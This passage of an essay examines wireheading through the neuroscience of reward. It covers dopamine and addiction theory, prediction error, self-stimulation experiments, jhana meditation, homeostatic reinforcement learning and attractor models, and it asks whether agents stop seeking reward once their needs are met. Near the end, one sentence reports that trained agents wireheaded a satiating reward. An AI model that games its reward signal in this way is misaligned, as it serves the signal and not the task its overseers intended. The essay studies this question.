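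The theory doesn't require that the drug become less enjoyable. In a ten-year study of drinkers, those who developed alcohol use disorder reported wanting alcohol more and more, while their liking for it stayed high and stable. Parkinson's patients provide a clearer test because doctors raise their dopamine activity to treat the disease. Up to 45% of those who take drugs that directly stimulate dopamine receptors may develop strong new urges, such as to gamble, shop or binge on food. Some patients also take far more L-DOPA than prescribed, and may visit several neurologists to get it, though they don't necessarily like it more than other patients do.

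Wanting can even occur without awareness. In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They said both buttons were worthless and insisted they were pressing the two equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more.

In the most extreme case, rats sought out electric shocks. Researchers used light to stimulate the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion, whenever a rat came near a rod that gave mild shocks. Rats normally avoid such a rod after one or two touches, but these rats kept returning to touch it and climbed over a barrier to reach it. When the researchers paired the same stimulation with sugar instead, the rats pursued sugar and ignored cocaine. Robinson and Berridge say that the stimulation doesn't increase liking and that the shocks remained unpleasant. If so, an animal can work hard for something that gives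 it no pleasure.

George Koob and others instead explain addiction mainly as an attempt to escape withdrawal and other distress. Robinson and Berridge agree that many people take drugs for this reason, but point out that people also relapse months after withdrawal has ended. Researchers also disagree about whether Robinson and Berridge's theory covers heroin and similar drugs, which some think can be addictive without the dopamine system. In *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, Robinson and Berridge (2026) argue that it does. This debate matters for wireheading because neither side explains compulsive use by great pleasure, and a person may press a button as often for relief as for fun.

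### A signal that disappears when the reward is expected

Dopamine also has a role in learning. Many dopamine neurons signal *reward prediction error*, which is the reward received minus the reward predicted. This is the term in brackets in the update rule for the machine with the lever. Suppose a monkey gets a drop of juice worth 10 after each flash of light, and its prediction moves halfway towards the reward each time.

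| Occasion | Predicted | Received | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First drop | 0 | 10 | +10 |
| Second drop | 5 | 10 | +5 |
| Third drop | 7.5 | 10 | +2.5 |
| After long practice | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| A bigger drop than usual | 10 | 15 | +5 |
| No juice | 10 | 0 | −10 |

After long practice, the dopamine neurons stop responding to the juice and respond instead to the flash, which is now the first sign that juice is coming. The juice is the same and the monkey may enjoy it as much as ever, so the dopamine signal is a poor measure of pleasure.

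Wolfram Schultz, who helped to identify the signal, argues that it nevertheless drives animals towards ever better rewards. *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization* (Schultz, 2024) starts from the self-stimulation experiments, which he takes to show that animals are attracted to bursts of dopamine activity. Outside the laboratory, an animal gets such a burst only when something turns out better than predicted. The burst raises the prediction, so each reward has to be better than the last to have the same effect, until the animal can find nothing better. In the juice example, to get an error of +5 every time, a monkey would need drops worth 5, then 7.5, then 10, then 12.5.

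A thermostat corrects errors by returning the room to a fixed temperature, whereas a prediction error moves the reference point itself, so no level of reward is permanently enough for the animal. Schultz suggests that this may explain why people soon get used to a higher income and why they become restless and greedy.

In this simple model, an animal couldn't gain for long by lowering its expectations and then enjoying the surprise. Each error moves the prediction by half the error, so the errors add up to twice the net rise in the prediction. If the best available juice is worth 10, an animal that starts with a prediction of 0 can never collect a total of more than 20, because disappointments subtract from the total. It could collect more only if better rewards became available or a laser triggered the signal directly.

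Schultz's argument depends on animals being attracted to the signal itself. But a signal could teach an animal to seek juice without the animal seeking the signal, much as reward in Turner's example teaches an AI to put rubbish in bins. Schultz also admits that he goes for a good piece of chocolate even when it is no better than predicted, because he likes it. So the spiral is at most one of several things that motivate people.

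### Rats that learned from a signal they would not work for

In *Cognitive representations of intracranial self-stimulation of midbrain dopamine neurons*, Millard, Hoang and colleagues (2024) tested whether rats will work for a dopamine signal of roughly natural strength. During a natural prediction error, dopamine neurons typically fire 10 to 20 times a second for about half a second. The researchers used light to stimulate these neurons for a full second, at 20 pulses a second in six rats and 50 pulses a second in five.

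The rats first learned that one sound predicted the stimulation and another predicted a sugar pellet. They then learned to press one lever for stimulation and another for pellets. At first every press produced a reward. Later, only one press in five did on average, and finally one in ten.

The 20 Hz rats pressed for stimulation when every press delivered it, but did not keep it up when each stimulation required more presses. They continued to work for pellets that required the same number of presses. The 50 Hz rats worked about as hard for stimulation as for pellets.

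The researchers then played the sounds while both levers were available but neither delivered a reward. A sound that had merely acquired a general value should have made the rats press both levers more, while one that brought a particular reward to mind should have made them press the lever for that reward. The pellet sound made both groups press the pellet lever. The stimulation sound made the 50 Hz rats press the stimulation lever but had no such effect on the 20 Hz rats. The 50 Hz rats seemed to have learned to expect the stimulation as a distinct event, as they would a particular food.

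The 20 Hz stimulation could still teach rats about a reward, even though it wasn't much of a reward itself. In another experiment, nine rats already knew that a light predicted food, so they should have ignored a sound added to the light. This is the blocking effect that Byrnes relies on. When 20 Hz stimulation accompanied the food, the rats learned about the sound anyway. The researchers then made some of the rats ill after eating that food, and those rats responded less to the sound, so they had evidently learned which food it predicted.

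This weakens Schultz's case, since the experiments in which animals work hardest for dopamine stimulation may reveal little about natural signals, but it doesn't refute the case. The 20 Hz rats did press when few presses were required, so the signal may have had a value too small to be worth ten presses. A natural reward may also produce a stronger signal than 20 Hz stimulation, because a food pellet released more dopamine in the nucleus accumbens than the 20 Hz stimulation did, and about as much at its peak as the 50 Hz stimulation. The groups were also small.

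Even the vigorous pressing at 50 Hz doesn't show that the animals felt pleasure. Millard and colleagues did not measure liking, and they think the stimulation creates a sensory event with no counterpart in ordinary learning, though drugs may produce something similar. Animals would also press often if the stimulation produced relief, wanting without liking, or a sensation they had learned to pursue. Pleasure alone also doesn't easily explain why the woman begged her family to take her stimulator away and then demanded it back.

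### Bliss that people forget to use

Some meditators report the reverse, great pleasure with little urge to pursue it. *Jhana* is a series of eight states that Buddhists have described for over two thousand years. A meditator enters the first by concentrating on a pleasant sensation. Feeling good then becomes another reason to feel good, until the pleasure is intense. The later states are calmer.

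Nick Cammarata, an AI researcher, tried for several years before reaching the first jhana in 2021. Cammarata describes it as far better than sex, available on demand and free of side effects, yet kept up a normal job and social life and often forgot that jhana was an option. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander discussed these reports on the blog Astral Codex Ten in October 2022. Alexander couldn't see how normal models of reward would explain them, since an experience that is almost as pleasurable as possible should reinforce whatever led to it. Alexander wondered whether the brain's reward system would register jhana as a disappointment in someone who had spent six months learning to reach it.

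The writer Sasha Chapin reports a similar experience in *Pure Pleasure Isn't What You Want, or, Notes on the Jhānas*. Chapin made jhana the core of a meditation practice for two months, then tired of it and returned only once or twice a month. Chapin thinks this is because people want many things that usually come with pleasure, such as security, food, company and novelty, and pleasure without them gets boring. Alcohol comes with company and status, which jhana does not. A friend of Chapin's who drank beer alone in a brightly lit room, paying attention to its effects, found it much less compelling than usual.

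Others report something closer to having had enough. According to an essay in Asterisk, Cammarata now rarely practises and compares jhana to water, which is all a thirsty person can think about until they drink. The essay's author reached the first jhana within an hour of practice at a retreat, and within two days found it so cloying that slipping into it involuntarily became a problem.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Jhanas*, Alexander counted 21 commenters who claimed to have experienced jhana and seven who were fairly sure it wasn't real as described. The doubters objected that nobody else can check such reports, that people gain admiration by making them, and that memories of spiritual experiences improve with retelling. Alexander replied that we accept people's reports of migraines and of the drug MDMA, and that intense pleasure breaks no law of physics.

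That is a fair defence of the claim that jhana exists, but it gives less support to the claim that jhana is better than sex. One commenter, whose teachers had confirmed the jhanas, found them only "kinda nice", and a few others were lukewarm. If their reports are typical, there is much less to explain, because plenty of people neglect mildly pleasant activities that take effort. The commenters are also a skewed sample, since anyone who had abandoned ordinary life for bliss would be less likely to discuss it on a blog. Many Buddhist teachers have discouraged jhana as a hedonistic distraction, so they evidently thought that some students might find it hard to resist.

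One commenter suggested that meditators don't become addicted to jhana because bliss they can produce reliably is no longer surprising, so it causes little prediction error and triggers little dopamine. But this explains only why the habit would stop getting stronger. A monkey that expects juice worth 10 still values it at 10, and should still choose it over anything worth 9. Another suggestion is that jhana, like a slow-release drug, comes on too gradually to be addictive, but one meditator claimed to enter it in a second or less. Boredom and competing needs fit the reports better, because they lower the value of more bliss even when it is easy to get.

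Laboratory evidence is limited. In *Case Study of Ecstatic Meditation*, Hagerty, Isaacs and colleagues (2013) scanned one man with about 6,000 hours of meditation practice. Activity in his nucleus accumbens rose in the second jhana but not in the third, which meditators report to be equally joyful. The researchers couldn't scan the first because his head moved too much. The increase was moderate, though he likened the state to opening a present and finding exactly what he had most wished for. They suggest that a modest reward signal may feel overwhelming when the rest of the brain is quiet. Their scanner couldn't distinguish dopamine activity from opioid activity, so the study can't show whether jhana is liking without wanting.

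Yang, Potash and colleagues (2025), in *The neuroscience of highly stable, positive, and refined states of consciousness*, scanned 20 experienced meditators. Activity at neighbouring points in the substantia nigra, which contains dopamine neurons, and in the orbitofrontal cortex was less synchronised during jhana than when the meditators counted or recalled the past week. Hagerty's team had found higher activity in part of the orbitofrontal cortex, but they used a different measure and compared jhana with rest. The substantia nigra result would fit a pleasure that people feel little urge to seek, but it doesn't show how much dopamine the neurons release. Neither study tested how strongly the meditators wanted to return to jhana.

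It is therefore unsafe to assume that people will endlessly seek a great pleasure, although nobody has measured how pleasurable jhana is. At least some people who say they can have bliss whenever they like choose to do other things. To predict that they would never stop, one would have to assume that more bliss stays attractive however much they have had, and however hungry, lonely or bored they become.

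## How bounded needs turn reward-seeking into satisficing

A thirsty person with unlimited water drinks a glass or two and then loses interest. The economist Herbert Simon thought a lot of behaviour works this way. In the mid-1950s, he argued that people and animals rarely have the information or computing power to find the best option, so they look for one that is good enough, which he called *satisficing*. One of his articles describes an imaginary creature that explores until it finds food, eats, and then rests until it is hungry again. The creature can meet several needs this way without ranking all its options on a single scale.

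People now use "satisficing" for at least three different rules. Suppose an agent needs 2,000 calories a day and has already had them when someone offers it another 1,000. An agent that stops at a threshold doesn't care whether it gets them. An agent that returns to a set point turns them down, because eating too much would also move it away from that point. An agent that chooses at random among good-enough options might have picked a 3,000-calorie plan in the first place, since any plan with at least 2,000 was good enough. AI researchers have proposed a version of random choice called *quantilising*, in which an agent picks at random from, say, the best 10% of its plans instead of looking for the best one.

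*Hedonic Loops and Taming RL*, an essay on controlling agents that learn from reward, argues that the brain does something more complex than quantilising. It compares the brain to a control system that makes each goal more or less important as the body's needs change. This most resembles returning to a set point, the version with the most developed mathematics.

### Reward as a fall in drive

In the 1940s the psychologist Clark Hull proposed that outcomes are rewarding because they reduce a bodily need. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, combined this idea with reinforcement learning. They describe the body as a list of quantities, such as glucose, water and temperature, each with a set point. *Drive* is the distance between the body's current state and its set points:

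D = (|s₁ − h₁|ⁿ + |s₂ − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

Here h is the current level of each quantity and s is its set point, while n and m determine how drive grows as the body gets further from its set points. The reward from an outcome is the fall in drive it causes.

When n is 2 and m is 1, drive is the sum of the squared deficits. Suppose an agent's hunger and thirst are both 0.6, so its drive is 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72. It starts by eating.

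| Action | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat away 0.4 of hunger | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Then eat away the last 0.2 of hunger | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Or drink away 0.4 of thirst instead | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.32 |

After the first helping, the agent does better to switch to water, even though it is still a little hungry. Another helping of 0.4 would take its hunger from 0.2 to −0.2, which is just as far from the set point, so the agent would earn no reward.

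Squaring the deficits gives the agent a reason to switch before its hunger is gone. If drive were the plain sum of the deficits, each 0.2 of food would earn the same reward of 0.2 until then.

Other values of n and m let one need suppress another. For example, if n is 4 and m is 2, quenching a thirst of 0.4 gives a reward of 0.16 when the agent has no other needs, but only about 0.03 when it also has a hunger of 0.6. Keramati and Gutkin cite evidence that hunger reduces sexual behaviour and that a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus.

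They prove that seeking this reward and keeping the body stable amount to the same thing, provided that the agent discounts later rewards and ends at its set points. The discounted total of its rewards is

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

where D₀ is the starting drive and D₁, D₂ and so on are the drives after each step. Since D₀ is fixed, the path with the most reward is the one with the least discounted drive along the way. Take the hungry and thirsty agent again, with γ at 0.9 and one step for each helping. If it eats 0.4, drinks 0.4, and then deals with the last 0.2 of each, it earns about 0.67. If it finishes eating before it drinks anything, it earns about 0.64.

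Without discounting, both orders would earn 0.72, which is the starting drive and the most the agent could earn unless its needs grew again. A path that nearly killed the agent before it recovered would earn the same. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that this is why animals discount the future. Their proof shows what this kind of reward favours but not that animals compute it, for which they rely on simulations that reproduce older experiments.

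In one of those experiments, rats received alcohol, which lowers body temperature, after a warning cue. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the cue came without the alcohol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent learns the same response, because warming up early keeps its temperature closer to the set point overall. So an agent rewarded only for meeting its needs can still learn to act before a need arises.

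An animal also has to judge how well a meal will meet its needs before digesting it. Keramati and Gutkin assume that it estimates this from taste and other sensations in the mouth. In a 1969 experiment by David McFarland, thirsty animals learned to peck a key for water in the mouth, but not for the same amount delivered straight to the stomach. Water delivered by either route still helped make them stop. The reward came from the estimate, but it was the water itself that reduced the need. The estimate can be wrong, as with saccharin, which tastes like food but provides no energy.

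To model overeating, Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus for very tasty food that doesn't depend on need. With squared deficits, a bonus of T on a portion of size K has the same effect as raising the set point by T/(2K). A bonus of 0.04 on portions of 0.2 would raise it by 0.1, so the agent would still stop eating, but later than it should.

The theory covers only rewards that correspond to a regulated need. Keramati and Gutkin leave open how to explain the rewards of company and novelty, which are among the things Chapin thought people miss in pure bliss.

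### Salt-deprived rats and the lever they had avoided

A change in need can make the same thing more or less pleasant. Berridge notes that warmth feels better to someone who is cold, and that seawater becomes pleasant to an animal that lacks sodium. It is less obvious whether an animal whose needs have changed has to try something before it starts to want it.

Mike Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested this with 12 rats. (Mike Robinson is not the Robinson who developed the theory of addiction with Berridge.) When a lever came out of one wall, the rat got a squirt of water three times as salty as the sea. A lever from the opposite wall was followed by sugar solution, and a third lever by nothing. The rats got the liquids whatever they did. They learned to nibble the sugar lever and back away from the salt lever, sometimes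 pressing themselves against the far wall.

After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with drugs that mimic a lack of sodium. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) explains that salt is useful for this kind of test because laboratory animals almost never run short of it, so the state is completely new to them. The next day, the levers appeared without any liquid. The rats went to the salt lever the first time they saw it, then sniffed and nibbled it. They treated the other two levers as before. Over 80% of them also made the facial movements that indicate liking, although the salt water had always tasted disgusting to them. Once their sodium was back to normal, the salt lever lost much of its appeal, even though the rats had liked the solution when they last tasted it.

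The update rule for the machine with the lever can't produce this result. Suppose the salt lever's learned value was −5. During the test the lever delivered nothing, so the value could rise towards 0 but never above it. Multiplying the old value by the rat's need for salt wouldn't help, since any positive multiple of −5 is negative. Mike Robinson and Berridge use a formula from the 2009 model that adds a term for the state of the body. If the term is 8, a cue worth −5 becomes worth 3. But something still has to make the term apply only to the salt lever.

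Dayan and Berridge (2014) argue in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* that the rats must have remembered that the lever predicted a salty taste, as well as how bad the taste had been. They call this model-based because it relies on knowledge of the outcome, though it needn't involve thinking through a sequence of actions. The lever may simply activate part of the brain's response to salt itself, an idea that goes back to Ivan Pavlov. Whatever makes salt attractive would then make the lever attractive too.

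Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, argue that the rats didn't need to plan. An animal could learn a separate value for each kind of reward, then add them up using its current needs as weights:

V = m₁V₁ + m₂V₂ + …

Suppose the salt lever has a learned value of 5 for salt and 0 for everything else. If the weight on salt changes from −1 to 1, the lever's total value rises from −5 to 5 with no new learning, and the sugar lever's value stays the same. Fruit flies also adjust their behaviour to their needs, Millidge and colleagues point out, although they have no cortex, the part of the brain that researchers usually associate with planning. Millidge and colleagues also reanalysed recordings from 19 dopamine neurons in one monkey, and found that some responded more to signs of food and others more to signs of juice. They describe this test as preliminary, and data from one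 monkey can't support a much stronger conclusion.

The salt experiment is consistent with both accounts. In both, the rat stores what kind of outcome follows the lever, and something inborn has to link a lack of sodium to the appeal of salt. Planning seems unnecessary for a rat that just walks up to a lever, but the evidence on actions such as pressing it is mixed. In some earlier experiments, salt-deprived rats didn't work for salt until they had tasted it while deprived, while in others they immediately pressed a lever they associated with salt.

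Need also changes the reward signal. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) reports recordings from dopamine neurons in rats tasting salt. The neurons' activity normally fell below baseline, but after sodium depletion it rose sharply, with larger peaks than for sugar. The same salty drop can therefore discourage a behaviour on one day and strengthen it on another, as Keramati and Gutkin's definition of reward implies.

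### Pleasure that returns to a baseline

Pleasure can fade even when circumstances stay good. Someone who moves to a nicer flat may be delighted for a month and then feel about as happy as before. This is *hedonic adaptation*, or the "hedonic treadmill". A simple version of the loop is

pleasure = baseline + (circumstances − reference level)

with the reference level moving part of the way towards the person's circumstances each month. If the circumstances improve by 8 and the reference level moves halfway each time, pleasure is 8 above the baseline at first, then 4, then 2, then 1. After a setback, the same process brings pleasure back up.

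Hunger and the hedonic treadmill affect behaviour differently, though *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL* treats them as examples of the same thing. Eating brings the body to a fixed set point, and then food loses its appeal. In hedonic adaptation the reference level moves, as the prediction does in Schultz's account of dopamine. Adaptation alone therefore leaves a pleasure-seeker restless, and it takes something like a fixed set point to make them stop.

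The essay describes these loops as one of the brain's main protections against wireheading, though only a partly successful one. Its author expects that many people would remove them if they could, to have pleasure without building up a tolerance to it. The essay also says that the return to the baseline seems to fail in severe depression. These are informal observations, and the essay does not measure how completely people adapt.

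### Robots that have to eat and drink

Set points define an agent's goals, but a short-sighted agent can still switch between them too often. Suppose the agent with squared deficits takes bites and sips worth 0.2 each and always picks whichever gives more reward at that moment. Starting with equal hunger and thirst, it would alternate between a bite and a sip. This works if the food and water are side by side but fails if they are at opposite ends of a field. Researchers who design such agents call this excessive switching "dithering".

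At the University of Hertfordshire, Lewis and Cañamero (2016), in *Hedonic quality or reward?*, studied how simulated pleasure affects this problem. They put a small humanoid robot in an arena two metres square, with red balls as food and green balls as drink. Its hunger and thirst both rose steadily, and it "died" if either reached 100. If it ate and drank nothing, this took 3 minutes and 20 seconds. The strength of each motivation was

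motivation = deficit + (deficit × α × cue)

The cue was the apparent size of the nearest ball of the right colour, or zero if the robot couldn't see one. The simulated pleasure, α, made whatever was in view more attractive. Suppose the robot has hunger at 40 and thirst at 50 and can see only a food ball with a cue of 1. With α at 0.1, its motivation to eat is 44, so it goes looking for a drink. With α at 0.6, its motivation to eat is 64, so it eats.

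In some runs α was fixed. In others, each bite or sip released a simulated hormone that raised α for a few seconds. The researchers ran each setting ten times in an easy arena and ten times in a harder one where a box blocked the view and the food and drink were in different areas. They calculated "discomfort" from the robot's deficits, with 100 meaning death.

| Simulated pleasure | Average discomfort, easy arena | Deaths in 10 runs, hard arena |
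|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.1 | 49.8 | 9 |
| Fixed at 0.35 | 33.3 | 2 |
| Fixed at 0.6 | 27.1 | 4 |
| Raised by eating and drinking | 39.7 | 5 |

The robot never died in the easy arena, where more pleasure was better. In the hard arena, a robot with too little pleasure gave up on each ball too early, and one with a lot of it spent time on balls it didn't urgently need. With α at 0.6, the robot's average discomfort was slightly lower than at 0.35, but one of its needs was more likely to reach the fatal limit while it attended to the other. With only ten runs, the difference between two deaths and four could be chance, though the difference between two and nine is hard to explain that way.

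Lewis and Cañamero then made drink scarce, with two green balls and six red ones, and added a burst of pleasure unrelated to need. The robot died in four of ten runs without the extra pleasure, three when it came from eating, and one when it came from drinking. The differences are again small, but a plausible explanation for the last result is that the extra pleasure kept the robot drinking after hunger had become its larger need, so it set off on its next search with more in reserve.

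This resembles the bonus that Keramati and Gutkin use to explain overeating, but here it may have helped. Lewis and Cañamero acknowledge that it could also draw a robot to something very pleasant that does it little good. The robots didn't learn from reward, and their "pleasure" was only a number that changed how strongly they responded to what they saw.

### A maximiser of something bounded

Keramati and Gutkin's agent stops eating when it has had enough because doing so maximises its reward. In the comments on *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL*, one reader asks why ordinary reinforcement learning couldn't handle hunger in the same way. The designer could include the stomach's contents in the state and make food rewarding only when the stomach is empty. The designer could add a threshold just as easily, with a reward of 1 for enough and 0 for less. Random choice is harder to include, because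 an agent that knowingly picks a worse plan isn't maximising the score it uses to rank plans.

This objection is largely correct. An animal that stops eating can't be maximising food, but it may still be maximising reward.

In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton propose the much more general idea that intelligence and its associated abilities all serve to maximise a single reward. This reward is a *scalar*, one number at a time, which they say can represent a weighted combination of goals. In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues argue that an intelligent agent needs a separate reward for each goal.

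One of their arguments concerns the weights. Suppose an agent that needs 10 units each of food and water has three plans. One provides 10 of food and no water, another 10 of water and no food, and the third 4 of each. If the weights add up to 1, the balanced plan always scores 4 and the better of the other two always scores at least 5, so no choice of weights would favour the balanced plan. This is a reason not to add up weighted amounts, but it doesn't rule out using a single number. With squared deficits, the balanced plan leaves a drive of 6² + 6² = 72 and each of the others leaves 100, so Keramati and Gutkin's agent would choose the balanced plan.

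Vamplew and colleagues also point to strict priorities, as when an agent puts safety first and considers cost only to break ties. When safety and cost can both vary continuously, no single number can represent this ordering. A single number can represent it if there are only finitely many possible outcomes, so the limitation may not matter much in practice.

Their argument about changing goals is stronger. Suppose one door leads to 5 units of food and another to 5 of water, and the agent has learned only that each door is worth 5. If thirst then triples the value of water, the water door is worth 15, but the agent still has it recorded as 5. An agent that had recorded food and water separately could switch to the water door at once. A scalar learner could store different values for different levels of thirst if thirst were part of the state, but it would normally have to learn them by trying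 the doors while thirsty. The rats in the salt experiment had no such practice. *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL*, whose author also proposed the reward-bases model, gives the same answer to the reader's question.

Vamplew and colleagues accept that the brain may compare options in something like a common currency, but say that its exchange rate with each need keeps changing. They also accept that an agent trained on one reward might develop several of its own, as animals did under natural selection. So the two sides could agree that an agent ranks its options on one scale. The rats show that this ranking has to draw on separate information about what each option provides, because otherwise a new need couldn't change it so quickly.

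Whatever we call them, bounded needs change how an agent weighs competing goals. More food or water is worth very little to an agent close to its set points, so even a weak competing goal can take priority, whereas an agent that always wants more may value the thousandth unit as much as the first. Olds's rat with an electrode in the septal area behaved as if the current met a need. The rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus did not, which suggests that the current kept rewarding them without reducing any need that would have made them stop.

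## How competing attractors divide behaviour between goals

An agent with several bounded needs still has to decide when to switch between them. A short-sighted agent may dither between food and water. Animals mostly don't, which some neuroscientists explain by treating goals as attractors.

An animal's choice between eating and pressing a lever that stimulates its brain can be pictured as a ball in a landscape with two valleys, one for each activity. The ball's position represents what the animal is currently set on doing. The ground is sticky, so the ball rolls downhill and stops at the bottom instead of swinging up the far side. The bottom of each valley is an attractor, and all the ground that slopes towards it is its basin of attraction. A wider valley catches the ball from further away, and a deeper one is harder to leave.

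The ball also gets random jolts, which occasionally knock it over the ridge into the other valley. *Dynamical symmetries in the fluctuation-driven regime* (2025) describes changes of mind in these terms. When the evidence for two options is ambiguous, their valleys may be shallow and close together, so switches between them should be fairly common.

Learning changes the landscape by digging a valley where rewards have come in the past. Hunger, thirst or a burst of dopamine can then temporarily deepen or widen the valley, and eating or drinking fills it in again. If the food valley widens until it reaches the ball, the ball starts to roll towards food without being pushed.

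### A goal that dopamine builds and then reveals

*Dopamine builds and reveals reward-associated latent behavioral attractors* (Naudé, Sarazin and colleagues, 2024) develops this idea in a model called MAGNet, which combines a lasting effect of dopamine on learning with a brief effect on motivation. The Institut de Génomique Fonctionnelle, which was involved in the work, illustrates the difference with an apple tree. Someone who once found a delicious apple there doesn't climb the tree every time they see it, but may go looking for it when hungry.

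The model simulates a mouse in a round arena. A network of neurons sets the mouse's goals, and each neuron has a preferred location. The mouse's current position excites the neurons whose preferred location is there, and the mouse heads for the preferred location of the most active neurons. Before any learning, that is where the mouse already is, so it has nowhere else to go and circles the walls by default, as real mice do.

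When the mouse happens to cross a rewarded spot, it gets a burst of dopamine that strengthens connections between neurons that have just been active together. Over many visits, these neurons form a tightly connected group. The spot is now an attractor, but Naudé and colleagues call it "latent" because it draws the mouse in only from nearby. From further away, input from the mouse's own position still dominates the network.

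Dopamine's second effect is to make excitatory connections throughout the network more effective for less than a second. It multiplies their existing strength, so the strongest connections gain the most. Suppose a group of neurons needs an input of 4 to become active by itself. Connections within an ordinary group supply 1, and those within the learned group supply 3. If dopamine raises both by half, they supply 1.5 and 4.5, so only the learned group becomes active, and only during the dopamine burst. The mouse's goal then jumps to the rewarded spot, even from the far side of the arena, and the mouse heads there.

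In the landscape, learning digs a narrow pit, and dopamine briefly turns it into a wide, deep valley. Once the dopamine clears, the valley shrinks again, so the mouse can leave without first tiring of the spot. Naudé and colleagues didn't model a lever that releases dopamine with every press, but by the same logic, each press would dig the valley deeper and hold it open a little longer.

### Testing the model in mice

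To test the model, the researchers trained mice to visit the centre of a round arena by electrically stimulating each mouse's medial forebrain bundle whenever it got there. They then briefly stimulated the mouse's dopamine neurons with light when it was at least 10 centimetres from the centre. Each click by the experimenter had a one-half chance of delivering the light, and the clicks without light served as a comparison.

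In 11 mice, the light made movement towards the centre faster and straighter. It made the mice more likely to head for the centre from far away, but not from nearby. Mice whose dopamine neurons lacked the light-sensitive protein didn't respond.

The same stimulation had no detectable effect on the speed or direction of nine mice in a square arena where they had never received a reward. If dopamine only energised movement, they should have sped up there too. The comparison is imperfect because the square arena always came second and had no mark at its centre. The test also measured only movement, so it doesn't show that an attractor had formed in the brain. Mice might have behaved in much the same way if they remembered the centre as valuable and gave that value more weight during a burst of dopamine.

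The model could also explain some conflicting earlier results. In one experiment, stimulating dopamine neurons made rats start a task sooner, but only if they weren't already engaged in it. In others, suppressing dopamine had no effect on animals with their heads held still in front of a reward. Naudé and colleagues suggest that animals already close to a goal don't need dopamine to widen its basin. This explanation fits the results, but it depends on their assumption that the restrained animals counted as close to a goal.

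Naudé and colleagues had also trained mice in an arena with three marked spots, where each visit could trigger half a second of dopamine stimulation. The mice moved from spot to spot, as they had to, because no spot gave stimulation twice in a row. A mouse that wanted as much stimulation as possible would have done the same, so the alternation is not evidence that the mice were satisficing, or leaving each spot because they had had enough.

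In *Dopamine reveals adaptive learning of actions representation*, Come, Gulmez and colleagues (2024) used the same rule with electrical stimulation. In one version, the three spots delivered stimulation with probabilities of 100%, 50% and 25%. Going round all three would give an average of 0.58 stimulations per move, while shuttling between the best two would give 0.75. The mice came to favour the spots with higher probabilities and turned back more often. Their dopamine responses followed the prediction error at each spot. Ordinary value learning can therefore explain their choices without attractors.

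### When several valleys protect an agent

A small model can show what happens when the agent is free to stay. The agent has a need for food and a need for stimulation, and it pursues one at a time. At each step, the need it is pursuing falls by 0.2, but not below zero, and the other grows by 0.1. The agent switches when the other need exceeds the one it is pursuing by at least 0.3, a margin that acts as the ridge between the valleys.

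| Step | Need for stimulation | Need for food | What the agent does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | Presses the lever |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | Keeps pressing |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | Keeps pressing, though food is now the greater need |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.7 | Switches to food |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | Keeps eating |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | Keeps eating |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | Switches to the lever |

The agent keeps alternating, spending three steps at the lever and then three at the food. Each activity weakens its own pull while the other need grows, so the agent does not stay at either for long.

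Now suppose that stimulation never satiates and its pull stays at 0.8. The need for food grows from 0.4 and reaches its maximum of 1.0 after six steps. Food is then ahead by only 0.2, which is too small a lead to make the agent switch, so it starves even though food is its greater need.

A pull that never fades isn't enough to trap the agent. Any one of these changes would free it:

| Change to the trapped agent | What it does in the long run |
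|---|---|
| The pull of stimulation stays at 0.6 instead of 0.8 | Six steps at the lever, then three eating |
| The need for food has no maximum | Six steps at the lever, then three eating |
| The agent switches at a lead of 0.1 instead of 0.3 | Two steps at the lever, then one eating |

The lever captures the agent only if its constant pull is greater than the maximum need for food minus the margin, which here is 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.7. The margin stops the agent from dithering between food and lever, but it also makes capture easier.

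Animals will work for stimulation "even to the neglect of physiological needs", as the neuroscientist Peter Shizgal (2018) puts it, but at some electrode sites they still stop to eat. The rat that Valenstein and Beer followed for 20 days might resemble the agent with a constant pull of 0.6, which spends most of its time at the lever but regularly leaves to eat. The model doesn't show that a satiating reward is safe, and *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) reports that trained agents wireheaded such a reward.

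Reverdy and Koditschek (2017), in *A dynamical system for prioritizing and coordinating motivations*, studied a more realistic version of the switching agent, a simulated robot that has to keep visiting two places. The urgency of visiting each place follows the robot's distance from it with a delay, so urgency falls after the robot arrives and grows after it leaves, much as an animal's drive falls when it meets a need. The rule that turns urgency into motivation comes from a model of how honeybee swarms choose a nest site, in which bees that favour one site send "stop" signals to bees that favour another.

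The robot provably alternates between the two places for some settings, and simulations suggest that it usually returns to this pattern after a disturbance. With other settings, it reaches a deadlock and serves neither goal. Having two goals therefore doesn't guarantee a workable balance, even when each goal becomes less urgent once the robot reaches the place that serves it.

### Mice that switch at random

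The toy agent switches on a fixed schedule, but real animals are less predictable. In *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time* (2023), Richman, Ticea and colleagues gave hungry and thirsty mice a choice between salted liquid food and water, from two spouts equally close to the mouse's mouth. When a certain smell signalled that both were available, the mouse got a drop from whichever spout it licked first. The researchers named the test after Buridan's ass, the donkey in philosophy that can't choose between equally distant food and water.

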